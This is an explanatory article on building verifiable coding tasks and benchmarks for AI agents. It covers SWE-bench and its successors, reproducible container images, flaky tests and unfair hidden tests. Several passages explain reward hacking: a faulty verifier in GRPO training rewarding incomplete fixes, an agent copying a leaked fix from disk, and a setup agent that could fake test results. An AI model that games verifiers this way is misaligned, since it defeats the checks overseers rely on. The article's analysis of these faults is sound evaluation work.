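# Designing verifiable coding tasks for training and evaluating AI agents

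## What a verifiable coding task consists of

In a verifiable coding task, an AI agent does a piece of programming work and a program checks whether the work is correct. The agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command and reads the output, until it declares the work finished or reaches a set limit. Because nobody has to read the resulting code, researchers can give a model thousands of these tasks with little effort. A fixed set of tasks serves as a benchmark, on which an agent's score is the share of tasks it solves. Tasks are also used for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, the result of each check serves as the reward, and an algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

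Most of these tasks come from real open-source software, so describing them requires some programming terms. A repository is a project's code together with the recorded history of its changes. Each change is a commit, and each commit identifies one exact version of the code. A patch is a text file that lists lines to remove and lines to add. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, users report bugs and request features in issues. A contributor who wants to change a project opens a pull request, a proposed patch that the project's maintainers discuss and then merge or decline. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls a small part of the program and checks the result. A container is a software environment, started from a stored image, in which programs can run without affecting the rest of the machine.

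### The five parts

A task needs an instruction, a starting codebase with the software to run it, a set of tools and permissions for the agent, a reference solution, and a verifier. Datacurve's 2026 benchmark, *DeepSWE*, stores each task in a folder whose contents nearly match this list. One file contains the instruction exactly as the agent will see it. Another names the repository and the base commit, which is the version of the code the agent starts from. One subfolder contains the recipe for the software image, including the operating system, language, and libraries. Another contains the reference solution, a change already known to be correct, which papers often call the gold patch. The last contains the verifier, which determines after the run whether the agent solved the task and is usually a set of tests.

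The agent's tools have no folder of their own and come mostly from the harness, the software that starts the environment, connects the agent to it and later runs the verifier. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes the research institute's own runs of that benchmark, lists a shell for running commands, a text editor and a tool for applying patches. Permissions also matter, especially internet access, because an agent may be able to find the accepted fix for an old bug online. Datacurve's harness therefore keeps a list of permitted connections for each agent and blocks the rest.

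A benchmark score measures a model together with its tools. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% on the same tasks when its makers put custom software around it.

### One run, from start to verdict

The harness starts a container from the image, with the repository at the base commit, and passes the instruction to the agent. The agent explores the repository, edits files, probably runs the project's existing tests, and perhaps writes a few of its own. It should not see the reference solution or the hidden tests that decide the outcome. When it has finished, it commits its work. In the current version of DeepSWE, as Datacurve describes it, the harness extracts those commits as a patch, applies the patch in a fresh container, and runs the hidden tests there. It then writes the result to a file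 as a 1 or a 0, along with the fraction of tests that passed.

Task builders need a reference solution beforehand to show that a solution exists and that the tests accept at least one. Reviewers also consult it when they suspect that something is wrong, but it is not used in grading.

Some runs never reach the tests, so somebody has to choose rules for scoring them, and each rule changes what a failure means. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023), which set the pattern for most later benchmarks of this kind, gave a zero to any patch that would not apply even after an automatic repair of its formatting. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's leaderboard counts a run as a failure if it times out or if the agent accumulates more text than the model can take in, but does not count errors by the model's provider or in the infrastructure.

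### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues built each task's verifier from the project's own tests. They ran the tests at the base commit, then again after applying the reference solution. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are fail-to-pass tests, which check for the behaviour that the issue requests. Tests that pass both times are pass-to-pass tests, which catch damage to what already worked. They discarded any test that failed the second time, whether or not it had passed the first. The agent's patch counts as correct only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the log counts as failed. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

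An invented bug makes this concrete. A small program splits restaurant bills, and a user complains: "The shares don't add up to the total."

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    share = total_cents // people      # whole cents, rounded down
    return [share] * people            # the same share for everyone

def test_no_cent_is_lost():            # fail-to-pass
    assert sum(split_bill(1000, 3)) == 1000

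def test_even_split():                 # pass-to-pass
    assert split_bill(900, 3) == [300, 300, 300]
```

The starting code splits 1,000 cents among three people as 333 each and loses one cent, so `test_no_cent_is_lost` fails, though `test_even_split` passes. The reference solution hands out the leftover cents one at a time, which makes the shares 334, 333 and 333, and both tests pass.

Suppose an agent adds a cent to the first person's share every time. The shares of a 1,000-cent bill now add up correctly, but a 900-cent bill, which divides evenly, is split into 301, 300 and 300, so the pass-to-pass test fails. Jimenez and colleagues call this outcome "Breaking Resolved", and the verdict is 0. A more careful agent adds the cent only when the division leaves a remainder. Both tests pass and the verdict is 1, but the code is still wrong because splitting 1,001 cents among three people leaves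 two cents over, and the patch assigns only one of them.

### When the verdict is a reward

In a benchmark, the verdict on the bill-splitter would be averaged with those on several hundred other tasks, so one mistaken pass would hardly change the score. The model would also stay the same whatever the verdict. In training, the verdict changes the model, and the effect of a mistaken pass is not averaged out over hundreds of tasks in the same way. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 5,545 tasks with 32 rollouts (complete attempts) per task. It used a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that compares the attempts at a task with one another. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0, from which the group's average is subtracted. If *k* of the 32 attempts pass, a passing attempt therefore gets 1 − *k*/32 and a failing one gets −*k*/32.

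Suppose a task is too hard for the model, but in two of the 32 attempts it produces an incomplete fix that the tests accept. The average reward is about 0.06, so relative to that average the two bad solutions get +0.94 each and the thirty failed attempts get −0.06. Training then makes the bad fix more likely. In a benchmark, the same flaw would only have added a false 6% success rate on one task. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the verifier's approval without doing the intended work, and repeatedly sampling against a faulty verifier is likely to produce it.

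A less direct way to train on a verifier's verdicts is to use them to select attempts for a model to imitate. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,906 attempts by a strong model, kept the 36% that passed, and after further filtering trained a weaker model to imitate 5,016 of them. The weaker model doesn't interact with the verifier during training, so it can't search for gaps in it, but it still learns to imitate any attempts that the verifier wrongly passed.

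### Two wrong verdicts, and a fault that leaves the verdict right

A verifier can be wrong in two ways, and the bill-splitter can show both.

| | The verifier passes it | The verifier fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **The code does what the instruction asks** | Correct verdict | **False rejection.** The patch gives the spare cent to the last person, but a test demands exactly 334, 333, 333. |
| **The code does not do what the instruction asks** | **False acceptance.** The patch hands out one spare cent when there are two, and no test tries such a bill. | Correct verdict |

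The user never said who should pay the extra cent. A test that requires a particular answer is overly strict, because it demands a detail that the instruction neither states nor implies. Alternatively, if the restaurant does want the first person to pay, the prompt is underspecified, and one more sentence would fix it. In the case of false acceptance, the problem is a low-coverage test suite, which checks too little of the behaviour.

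OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a false rejection in a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings and asks whether something is wrong. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words the maintainers agreed on in the pull request discussion, which agents could not see. An agent that made the setting work, as a reasonable reader of the issue might, would fail.

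Leakage is a different kind of fault. Suppose the agent finds the repaired function in a newer copy of the library on the disk and pastes it in. The code is correct and the tests rightly pass it, but the score doesn't measure skill at fixing bugs, and training on the task teaches the model to search the disk. Better tests can't prevent this. Preventing it requires changing the starting codebase, the image and the permissions.

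### Four ways of obtaining tasks

How much trouble a task brings, and of which kind, depends a good deal on where it came from.

The oldest method is to mine past pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 of them from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Each of these provides the parts of a task. The code before the pull request is the starting codebase. The instruction is the issue text plus any comments made before the contributor's first commit, which excludes later discussion of the fix. Changes to test files go into the verifier, and all other changes form the reference solution. They then ran the tests before and after the fix and removed any task that would not install or run, or that had no fail-to-pass test. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests collected.

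Mining produces realistic tasks without extra effort, but the tests are its weak point. A maintainer writes a pull request's test with the finished fix in view and to protect that fix, so the test will probably reject some valid alternatives. Jimenez and colleagues partly addressed this by removing tasks whose tests crashed on a missing name before the fix, which suggests that the test calls a function the fix introduced. The filter missed the scikit-learn task because its test checks for a particular message, not a name. Mined tasks are also public, so a model may have seen the fix in training. Brand and Denain rate this risk as high and add that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier.

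Later work on SWE-bench has largely consisted of repairing mined tasks. When the benchmark appeared in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, working without a shell from files selected by a search algorithm. OpenAI suspected that some tasks were impossible, so it had 93 developers screen 1,699 of them. Three developers reviewed each task, and it was discarded if any of them reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Easier tasks alone cannot explain the increase, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. In 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Scale AI that was designed to be harder and less exposed to training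 data. Audits in 2026 still found faulty tests in both Verified and Pro.

Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Deng and colleagues mined pairs of consecutive commits instead of pull requests, taking the older commit as the starting point and splitting the difference into tests and a reference solution much as before. They left out small edits, and the average reference solution changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Engineers built the images by hand and ran the reference solution several times to remove flaky tests, whose results change between runs of identical code. People also read the fail-to-pass tests and dropped the irrelevant or overly broad ones. To keep the tests from rejecting correct solutions, they added written requirements to each instruction and, where it mattered, the names of the functions and classes that the tests would call. The paper acknowledges that the agent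 therefore has to carry out a well-described change, so the benchmark barely tests its ability to work out what a vague request means.

To limit contamination, SWE-Bench Pro uses public code only if it has a copyleft licence, on the theory that AI companies would have legal reasons not to train on it. It also includes 276 tasks built from private code bought from startups. Another 858 tasks are kept hidden as a check on the 731 public ones. The private code seems to be the stronger protection, since the idea that a licence keeps code out of training sets is a guess about how other companies behave.

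A second way to make tasks is to break working code on purpose. Yang and colleagues first got 128 Python repositories running, then introduced bugs by having a language model rewrite functions badly, using a script to delete conditions or swap operators, or having a model undo an old pull request in the current code. A bug became a task if it broke at least one test that had passed before, and a model wrote the issue from the bug, one of the failing tests and the test output. This produced 50,137 tasks for about $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. Bugs in code that the existing tests don't cover can't become tasks, because they don't make any test fail. The bugs also tend to be small, with a median of five edited lines.

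Researchers disagree about whether models learn less from artificial bugs than from real ones. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 500 successful attempts at tasks from SWE-smith, their dataset of artificial bugs, and it reached 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified. A model that other researchers had trained on 491 attempts at mined tasks from SWE-Gym reached 20.6%, but the two models used different tools. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) put both datasets through the same training procedure and found SWE-smith slightly worse, even though it has far more tasks. This comparison is fairer, but the paper also argues for its own mined dataset, and a slight gap in one experiment is weak evidence.

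Another way to create a task is to delete a feature from a codebase and ask an agent to restore it. In CodeMidas, an agent picks functionality that users can reach from outside, removes its core, tidies the remaining code into a sensible starting point and describes the missing behaviour in an instruction. Another agent writes tests by running the original code and recording what it does. The method needs no issue, pull request or existing test, so Ye and colleagues could cover 3,185 codebases in 23 languages. The tasks are also larger, with a median reference solution of 142 lines. However, the answer can leak, because copies of the deleted code survive in compiled files, caches and installed versions of the same project. Ye and colleagues remove these copies, then have an agent search for any they missed, and reject the task if a reviewer confirms that one remains.

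*Change2Task* (2026) combines deletion with mining by finding a feature that a past pull request added and removing it from the current code. In one example, the agent must "restore" an option of Towncrier, a tool for compiling release notes. The agent can infer from the word "restore" that a finished version exists, and in this case every public copy of the project contains it.

The remaining route is to write tasks from scratch. For DeepSWE, Datacurve had engineers devise 113 new tasks across 91 active repositories, each with its own solution and a verifier that checks behaviour. The engineers never submitted the solutions to the projects, so at release the solutions were not in any public code that a model could have trained on. A new solution has been through only the checks its author thought of, whereas a mined fix has been through a maintainer's review and, often, years of use. *DeepSWE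 v1.1* (2026), the note on a revision in June, reports repairs for dependency drift, where the libraries under a task change after its release, and the removal of flaky tests, with pass rates staying close to the old ones. An outside audit, *Auditing DeepSWE*, claims that four of the original reference solutions failed their own verifiers, but does not establish whether the cause was an authoring error or later drift. The audit is a thin source and deserves some caution, but any task's author can run the reference solution against its verifier before release.

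The newest source of tasks is recordings of developers working with coding agents. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turns these sessions into tasks. Because the sessions seldom come with usable tests, its software also writes the tests, then tries them on deliberately broken code and on the work of a solver that has not seen the tests.

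## Building a starting state that can be reproduced

Every task needs a copy of the software that installs and runs, and every attempt must start from an identical copy. Otherwise, two agents can write the same patch and get different verdicts. Old code seldom runs as is, because the third-party libraries it depends on have changed and it often needs an older version of the programming language.

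### From a commit to a stored image

The task builder first checks out the base commit, which restores the repository's files to that version, and then finds out what else the code needed at the time. Some projects include a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every library. Others give only the libraries' names, so the installer fetches the newest releases, which may have removed functions the old code calls. The build commands are usually in the README or in the configuration for continuous integration, the service that installs a project and runs its tests after each change.

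When a repository doesn't specify package versions, the commit date can be used to choose them. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a "time-machine" proxy that sits between Python's installer and the public package index and offers only versions released by the date of the base commit. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) uses a similar index to recreate the packages for 1,145 repositories as of an earlier and a later date. This is the basis for tasks in which an agent updates old code to work with newer packages. A date filter gives a plausible set of versions, but not necessarily the set the developers had installed, so somebody still has to run the tests.

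Once a combination works, the builder pins it by writing down the exact versions, and then packs everything into a container image. Docker, the most widely used container software, builds an image from a recipe called a Dockerfile. If the bill-splitter's base commit dated from April 2022, its recipe might look like this:

```dockerfile
# operating system and language
FROM python:3.9.11-slim
# fixed time zone, fixed seed for Python's hash function
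ENV TZ=Etc/UTC PYTHONHASHSEED=0
# the repository at the base commit
COPY split-bill/ /workspace/
WORKDIR /workspace
# pinned libraries
RUN pip install babel==2.9.1 pytest==7.1.1
```

The builder also records the command that runs the tests. The verifier looks up individual tests by name, so it can't use a summary such as "142 passed, 1 failed". In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) ask for a command that prints the name and result of every test and ignores results cached from earlier runs. A parser then turns the output into a list. In Scala, the names and order of the tests can vary in the printed output, so the parser reads a structured report instead. In C and C++, the command has to recompile the project after the patch, or the tests will run the old program.

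Finally, the builder removes any traces of the solution, uploads the image to a registry (a server that stores images) and records its digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents. The digest always refers to the same image, whereas the owner of a name such as `python:3.9.11-slim` can move it to a different one.

### Why the recipe is not enough

A Dockerfile takes only a few hundred bytes to store, but rebuilding an image from it later may fail or install different package versions. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, repeated 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, only 72% still produced an image. They could compare the packages in the new and original images in 1,096 cases, and in half of these at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Only 70 of the rebuilt images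 had every package at its old version.

Pinning helps less than one would expect. Malka and colleagues checked which Dockerfiles followed the usual advice, including pinning. Following it explained about 5% of the variation in whether a build still worked and 12% of the variation in how many packages had changed. One reason may be that a pinned package can install others that aren't pinned. The bill-splitter's recipe pins Babel, a library for formatting currencies and dates, but Babel installs pytz, a time zone library, for which the recipe gives no version.

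*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) found an even lower success rate. Of 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile, 56% produced an image, perhaps because the sample was not limited to Dockerfiles known to have worked. Of those images, 2.7% were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt under default settings. A coding task needs the same libraries in each rebuild, but it doesn't need identical bits, since a different timestamp in a log file will rarely change a test result.

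Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence so far on how often a rebuilt image changes a verdict. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, they re-ran the agents' patches from 1,929 archived evaluations on SWE-bench Verified tasks, three times per image. When they switched to rebuilt images, the majority verdict changed in 16 cases (0.83%), and the ranking of the agents stayed the same. This is reassuring, but all the tasks came from Django, Sphinx and Astropy, three well-maintained Python projects whose images many people had already used. I would expect a larger effect in a random sample of GitHub repositories.

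Stored images have drawbacks too, since they can disappear and are large. Malka and colleagues traced 3,620 of the original images to a registry and could retrieve only 1,541. The 235 images that Ding and colleagues downloaded for their work on SWE-bench Pro took up about 352 GB compressed, or 1.5 GB each. At that size, images for the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would take up about 48 TB, minus any data the images share. Badertdinov and colleagues supply ready-made images for those tasks but only installation instructions for about 120,000 others. If those instructions fail at the same rate as the Dockerfiles from 2023, more than a quarter will no longer build in two years.

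### What makes identical code give different results

An image fixes the files. A test result also depends on the date, the network, the machine and sometimes on luck.

Unpinned packages, including the tools that run the tests, are the most familiar cause. Ding and colleagues also saw pytest, Python's usual test runner, behave differently in eight of the 16 cases where the verdict changed with the rebuilt images, though they did not establish that this caused the change.

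A dependence on the system clock is harder to notice. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues removed outdated tests from SWE-bench Pro, including some that required the year to be 2025. Those tests would pass on every run in 2025, so repeating them that year would not have exposed the problem, but running them once with the clock set to 2026 would have.

Random seeds that aren't fixed cause intermittent failures. Python, for example, mixes a random number into the hash function that decides where a piece of text goes in a set, so a set of names can print in a different order each time the program starts. A test that compares the printed set with an expected line of text will pass or fail by chance unless the image fixes the seed, as the bill-splitter's recipe does. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports that a filter for unstable tasks removed 6.8% of the candidates from SWE-Gym and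 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench, two collections of mined tasks. Most of the rejected SWE-Gym tasks depended on the order of a set, on random hashing or on an unstated time zone.

Test order matters when one test changes state that another depends on. Suppose one of the bill-splitter's tests switches the currency to yen without switching it back, and another assumes the currency has cents. The cents test passes if it runs before the yen test and fails if it runs after. A runner that spreads tests over several processors may change their order between runs.

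Network calls make a test's result depend on somebody else's server. Two of the Sphinx tasks that Ding and colleagues repeated include required tests that fetch a page from the internet. The original evaluations had a connection but the repeats did not, so nine verdicts differed from the archived ones.

One remedy is to put everything the tests need into the image, as *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does in its training system. But a correct patch may need a library that the reference solution doesn't. Ding and colleagues tested this on 11 SWE-bench Pro tasks in Go, chosen because the reference solution changes the project's libraries. They cut off the network and supplied only the libraries that the reference solution uses. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but six of 15 agent patches that the benchmark had accepted now failed. On one task, three models had each added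 a version of a small library that was missing from the stored set. All six patches passed again once the libraries they needed were available.

Ding and colleagues selected these tasks for the problem, so six in 15 is not an estimate of how common it is. When they switched off the network for a broader sample, none of the 59 accepted Go patches they could test failed, though the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The six failures show that running the reference solution isn't enough to check whether an image works for other solutions. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro leave the network on during grading, including in the version they released in September 2026, because some Go tasks download libraries while the tests run.

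Processor and memory limits can also affect test results, because a slow machine can push a test past its time limit and a small one can run out of memory. When Ding and colleagues gave each container a quarter of a processor instead of four processors, only two of the 1,929 majority verdicts changed. Both were on one Sphinx task that was also unstable at full speed. Memory was more of a problem. In a sample of 120 SWE-bench Pro tasks, four from a single JavaScript project exceeded the 8 GiB limit, so their control runs could not finish.

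### The two basic runs, and how often to repeat them

Once the image is built, the builder runs the hidden tests twice. They must fail on the untouched codebase and pass after the reference solution is applied. If the untouched codebase passes, the tests don't check what the instruction asks for, and an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing. If it fails, the cause may be the bug or something irrelevant, such as a missing library. The second run distinguishes the two, because a missing library would make the reference solution fail as well.

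Each run needs a fresh container because tests leave files, databases and caches behind. A test might pass on the second run only because the first run downloaded its data. An agent's patch will be graded in a fresh container, so these runs should use one too.

A single run gives little evidence of whether a test is flaky, so careful builders repeat their runs. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) builds each environment three times, runs the reference solution three times, and keeps the task only if the results agree. Ye and colleagues use six fresh containers for each CodeMidas task, two for the starting codebase and four for the reference solution.

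Four clean runs don't show that a test is reliable. A test that fails at random 5% of the time, regardless of the code, passes four runs in a row with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. In general, a test that fails with probability *p* passes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring this below 5%, *n* has to exceed ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| How often the test fails at random | Chance that it survives four runs | Runs needed to bring that chance below 5% |
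|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 14 |
| 10% | 66% | 29 |
| 5% | 81% | 59 |
| 1% | 96% | 299 |

Four runs therefore catch little besides badly broken tasks. The two runs of the starting codebase are an even weaker check. If the bug is intermittent and the untouched code passes 20% of the time, there is a 64% chance (0.8²) that both runs fail as expected and the problem goes unnoticed.

Since the agent has to pass every test, each flaky test lowers the chance that a correct solution passes. If ten of a task's tests each fail independently 5% of the time, a correct solution passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. With 20 such tests, the probability is 36%. Repeated runs catch these tasks more easily, since with ten such tests the chance of four clean runs falls to 13%. The tasks that go undetected mostly have one or two flaky tests, or many that rarely fail. Fifty tests that each fail once in a thousand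 runs will together reject a correct solution about 5% of the time, the same as a single test that fails 5% of the time, although none of the fifty would seem flaky on its own.

Software researchers who study flaky tests run them many more times. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) uses 30 repetitions, which it describes as close to practice at the software company SAP, and mentions earlier work with up to 10,000. Thirty runs would miss about a fifth of the tests that fail 5% of the time, while 10,000 would catch nearly every test that fails once in 2,500 runs.

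For coding tasks, 59 runs look practical. Ding and colleagues' runs averaged about 21 seconds for SWE-bench Verified and 56 seconds for SWE-bench Pro, so 59 of them would occupy a container for between 20 minutes and an hour. The first few runs would eliminate the worst tasks, so only the remaining ones would need all 59. Spreading the runs over different machines and dates would also make sense. Seven of the disagreements that Ding and colleagues found with the archived verdicts appeared in all six runs on one machine and in none on a second.

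*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that reading a test's code often isn't enough to tell whether the test is flaky, because flakiness also depends on where and how the test runs. It attributes the good scores of earlier detectors partly to shortcuts in their benchmarks. But the models it examined found nearly every case of the kinds of flakiness that are typically visible in test code, so reading the code is a reasonable first pass.

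Builders also have to decide in advance what to do when the reference solution fails once. Ding and colleagues encountered an intermittent crash in Teleport, a Go program for controlling access to servers. It affected one of the reference solution's three runs on one task, as well as accepted agent patches on that task and another. Their rules required every reference run to pass, so the failed run made a whole part of their study inconclusive. They mention a training pipeline that instead retries a failed reference run up to ten times. Retrying keeps good tasks from being rejected because of a temporary infrastructure fault, but if one success is enough, a test that fails half the time will almost certainly be admitted.

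Du and colleagues handle infrastructure failures during training by giving the affected attempts no weight. This works when a container crashes, because the harness can detect the crash. But if a flaky test fails on a correct solution in an otherwise normal run, the harness can't tell it from any other failure, and the model is penalised.

### Letting agents do the building

People can build a few hundred environments by hand, as engineers did for SWE-bench Pro (Deng et al.). For training sets, researchers now use agents for most of this work.

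In SWE-rebench V2, the setup agent gets a terminal in a container that already has the right programming language. It reads the documentation and the continuous integration files, tries to install the project, reads the errors and tries again. When the test suite runs without installation problems, the agent records the working install commands and the test command, and the pipeline reruns them to confirm they work. Some tests may still fail at this stage, since an old project often has a few broken ones.

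Badertdinov and colleagues work out the setup once per repository, using the most recent task, and apply it to all the older ones. This saves a lot of computing, but a commit from five years earlier may have needed different libraries. They began with 583,809 candidate pull requests from 21,692 repositories. After setup and the two basic runs, 41,349 tasks from 4,006 repositories had at least one fail-to-pass test. Removing tasks with unclear issues left 32,079, in 20 languages.

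The agent had one attempt at each repository and succeeded on about 20% of them. Badertdinov and colleagues tested whether more attempts would help, using 103 repositories that already had working instructions written by people. An attempt succeeded if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the human-written instructions. The best agent succeeded on 27.1% of repositories with one attempt and 62.7% with ten. An older method, in which a model reads a fixed list of files and writes the instructions in three set steps, improved only from 12.1% to 15.7%. So the ability to run a command and react to the error seems to matter more than the number of attempts. They still chose one attempt per repository for the full dataset, to get the most tasks for their money.

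*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenSWE, a Python-only dataset with a separate environment for each pull request. One agent looks for setup instructions, another writes the Dockerfile and a third writes the script that runs the tests. The pipeline builds the image and uses the script for the two basic runs. A fourth agent reads the logs and sends corrections to whichever agent made the mistake, and the process repeats. It also reads the logs of successful runs, because the third agent could satisfy both conditions with a script that reports the expected result without running any tests.

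Much of the engineering in OpenSWE keeps the network and other jobs on the same machine from interfering with a task. Fu and colleagues prepared base images for Python 2.7 and 3.5 through 3.14, and copied each repository from a local store instead of downloading it. Every container gets 4 processor cores, at most 24 GB of memory and at most 200 GB of disk, so a busy machine is less likely to change the verdict. These limits also become part of the task, because a test suite that needs 20 GB of memory will pass here but crash on a machine that allows 8 GB.

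Fu and colleagues obtained 45,320 working environments from about 572,000 pull requests. That 8% yield is close to the 7% that SWE-rebench V2 achieved before its filter for unclear issues. The work took 64 machines about two weeks and cost $891,000, or roughly $20 per environment. They spent another $576,000 having a model attempt the tasks and selecting those of useful difficulty, which left about 9,000. Including both expenses, each environment they used for training cost about $160. They describe only one run under each condition, and a test that fails 5% of the time will pass a single run 95% of the time. An extra hour of container time for repeated runs would add very little to the cost per environment.

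When Fu and colleagues tried the 21,300 environments of the first SWE-rebench on their own machines, the reference solution no longer worked in about 12% of them, which left 18,800. They don't give the causes, which could be flaky tests, missing downloads or different limits, but the failures are a good reason to rerun the reference solutions before training on any borrowed dataset.

Automation also affects which software ends up in the tasks. *SWE-Next* (2026) accepts only Python repositories with a standard test runner, a setup that fits in a container and a manageable running time. SWE-rebench V2 covers many more languages but still needs each project to fit in a single container, which excludes systems that depend on several services or an outside database. *RepoLaunch* (2026) extends automatic building to Windows. Software that needs several machines to run is still mostly excluded,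 unless researchers grade the patches without executing them.

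## Tests that reject correct solutions

A task can pass both basic runs every time even if its tests reject most correct solutions. Those runs show that the tests accept the reference solution, which is only one of the patches a competent programmer might write.

Tests mined from pull requests are especially likely to reject correct solutions because maintainers write them to protect one particular fix. Such a test only has to work with the project's own code, so it can call a new helper function by name or compare an error message word for word. This strictness causes the project almost no trouble, because anyone who renames the function will update the test in the same commit. In a benchmark, the same test runs on code from an agent that has never seen the fix and has to guess the function's name or the exact wording of the message.

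Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, attribute much of the problem to solution fixation, in which people who have a solution in mind take its choices for granted and leave them out of the task description. With mined tasks, the missing details may also have come up in a conversation that the agent can't read. OpenAI notes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that issues and pull requests often involve long exchanges between maintainers and contributors.

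### Strict tests, missing requirements and wrong instructions

A hidden test is fair if the agent could have known that the behavior it checks was required. *Relic* (2026) states that a benchmark may hide test instances but not requirements. For example, if the prompt requires a program to read JSON and CSV files, a hidden test may use any valid JSON file, but it may not use a third format such as YAML.

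OpenAI's audits describe three faults that break this rule.

| Fault | What is wrong | What happens to an agent that does as the prompt asks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test accepts only one of several valid solutions | It passes if it happens to make the same choice as the maintainer |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits behaviour that the tests check | It passes if it also does work that nobody requested |
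| Misleading prompt | The prompt contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | It fails if the tests check the disputed point |

The task pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. Pylint checks Python code, and its companion program pyreverse draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes with which a programmer declares what kind of value a variable holds. The user gives a short example and asks for something like `a : String` in the diagram. The maintainers' fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports it by name:

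```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

An agent might put the same logic in an existing function, or call its helper `read_type_hint`, and its code could still draw the right diagram. Python would stop at the test file's import line because it can't find `get_annotation`, so no test in the file would run, including any that never use the function. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove tasks whose tests crash on a missing name, but they missed this one.

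Tests usually reject a working solution if it lacks a single name that the tests use but the prompt doesn't mention. Fei Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, withheld one such name from reference solutions known to work, and in 126 of 128 cases the tests no longer compiled.

The hidden detail can also be a return value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task from Django, a web framework, in which a date field crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. For other invalid dates, the field already returns whatever the user submitted, so an agent that follows this behaviour stops the crash but fails the test.

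The prompt for sympy-18199 is underspecified. SymPy is a library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reports that with *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, the function misses the answer *x* = 0. The pull request that fixed this also closed two other issues, and according to its notes, the function now supports composite moduli (values of *p* that aren't prime). The prompt contains only the user's report, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

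Those extra tests are reasonable in themselves, since they check behaviour that SymPy's users had asked for. Adding the two missing issues to the prompt or removing the tests for them would make the task fair. Aggarwal and Hu cite an earlier tool, PAIChecker, which found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt from a task involving the book catalogue OpenLibrary. The prompt specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two. An agent that follows the instruction fails, so training on this task would reward the model for ignoring instructions.

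Some tasks fit more than one category. In another Django task that Aggarwal and Hu discuss, the reported bug is that the `add` template filter fails to join ordinary text to "lazy" text, which Django doesn't evaluate until it is needed. One hidden test adds two lazy integers without using the filter. The task could be classed as having a test that is too strict about where the fix belongs, or a prompt that omits a feature.

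### What the audit of SWE-bench Verified measured

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that o3, one of its 2025 models, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

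OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the prompt left out. OpenAI first called these "narrow" and "wide" tests, and later renamed them overly strict tests and underspecified prompts. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. All of these tasks had passed the screening in 2024.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because o3 kept failing them, and faulty tests are one reason a model keeps failing. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* nevertheless reports that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. The audit supports a minimum of 82 in 500, or 16.4%. Some of the 362 unaudited tasks probably have faults too, because o3 can pass an unfair test by making the same choice as the maintainer.

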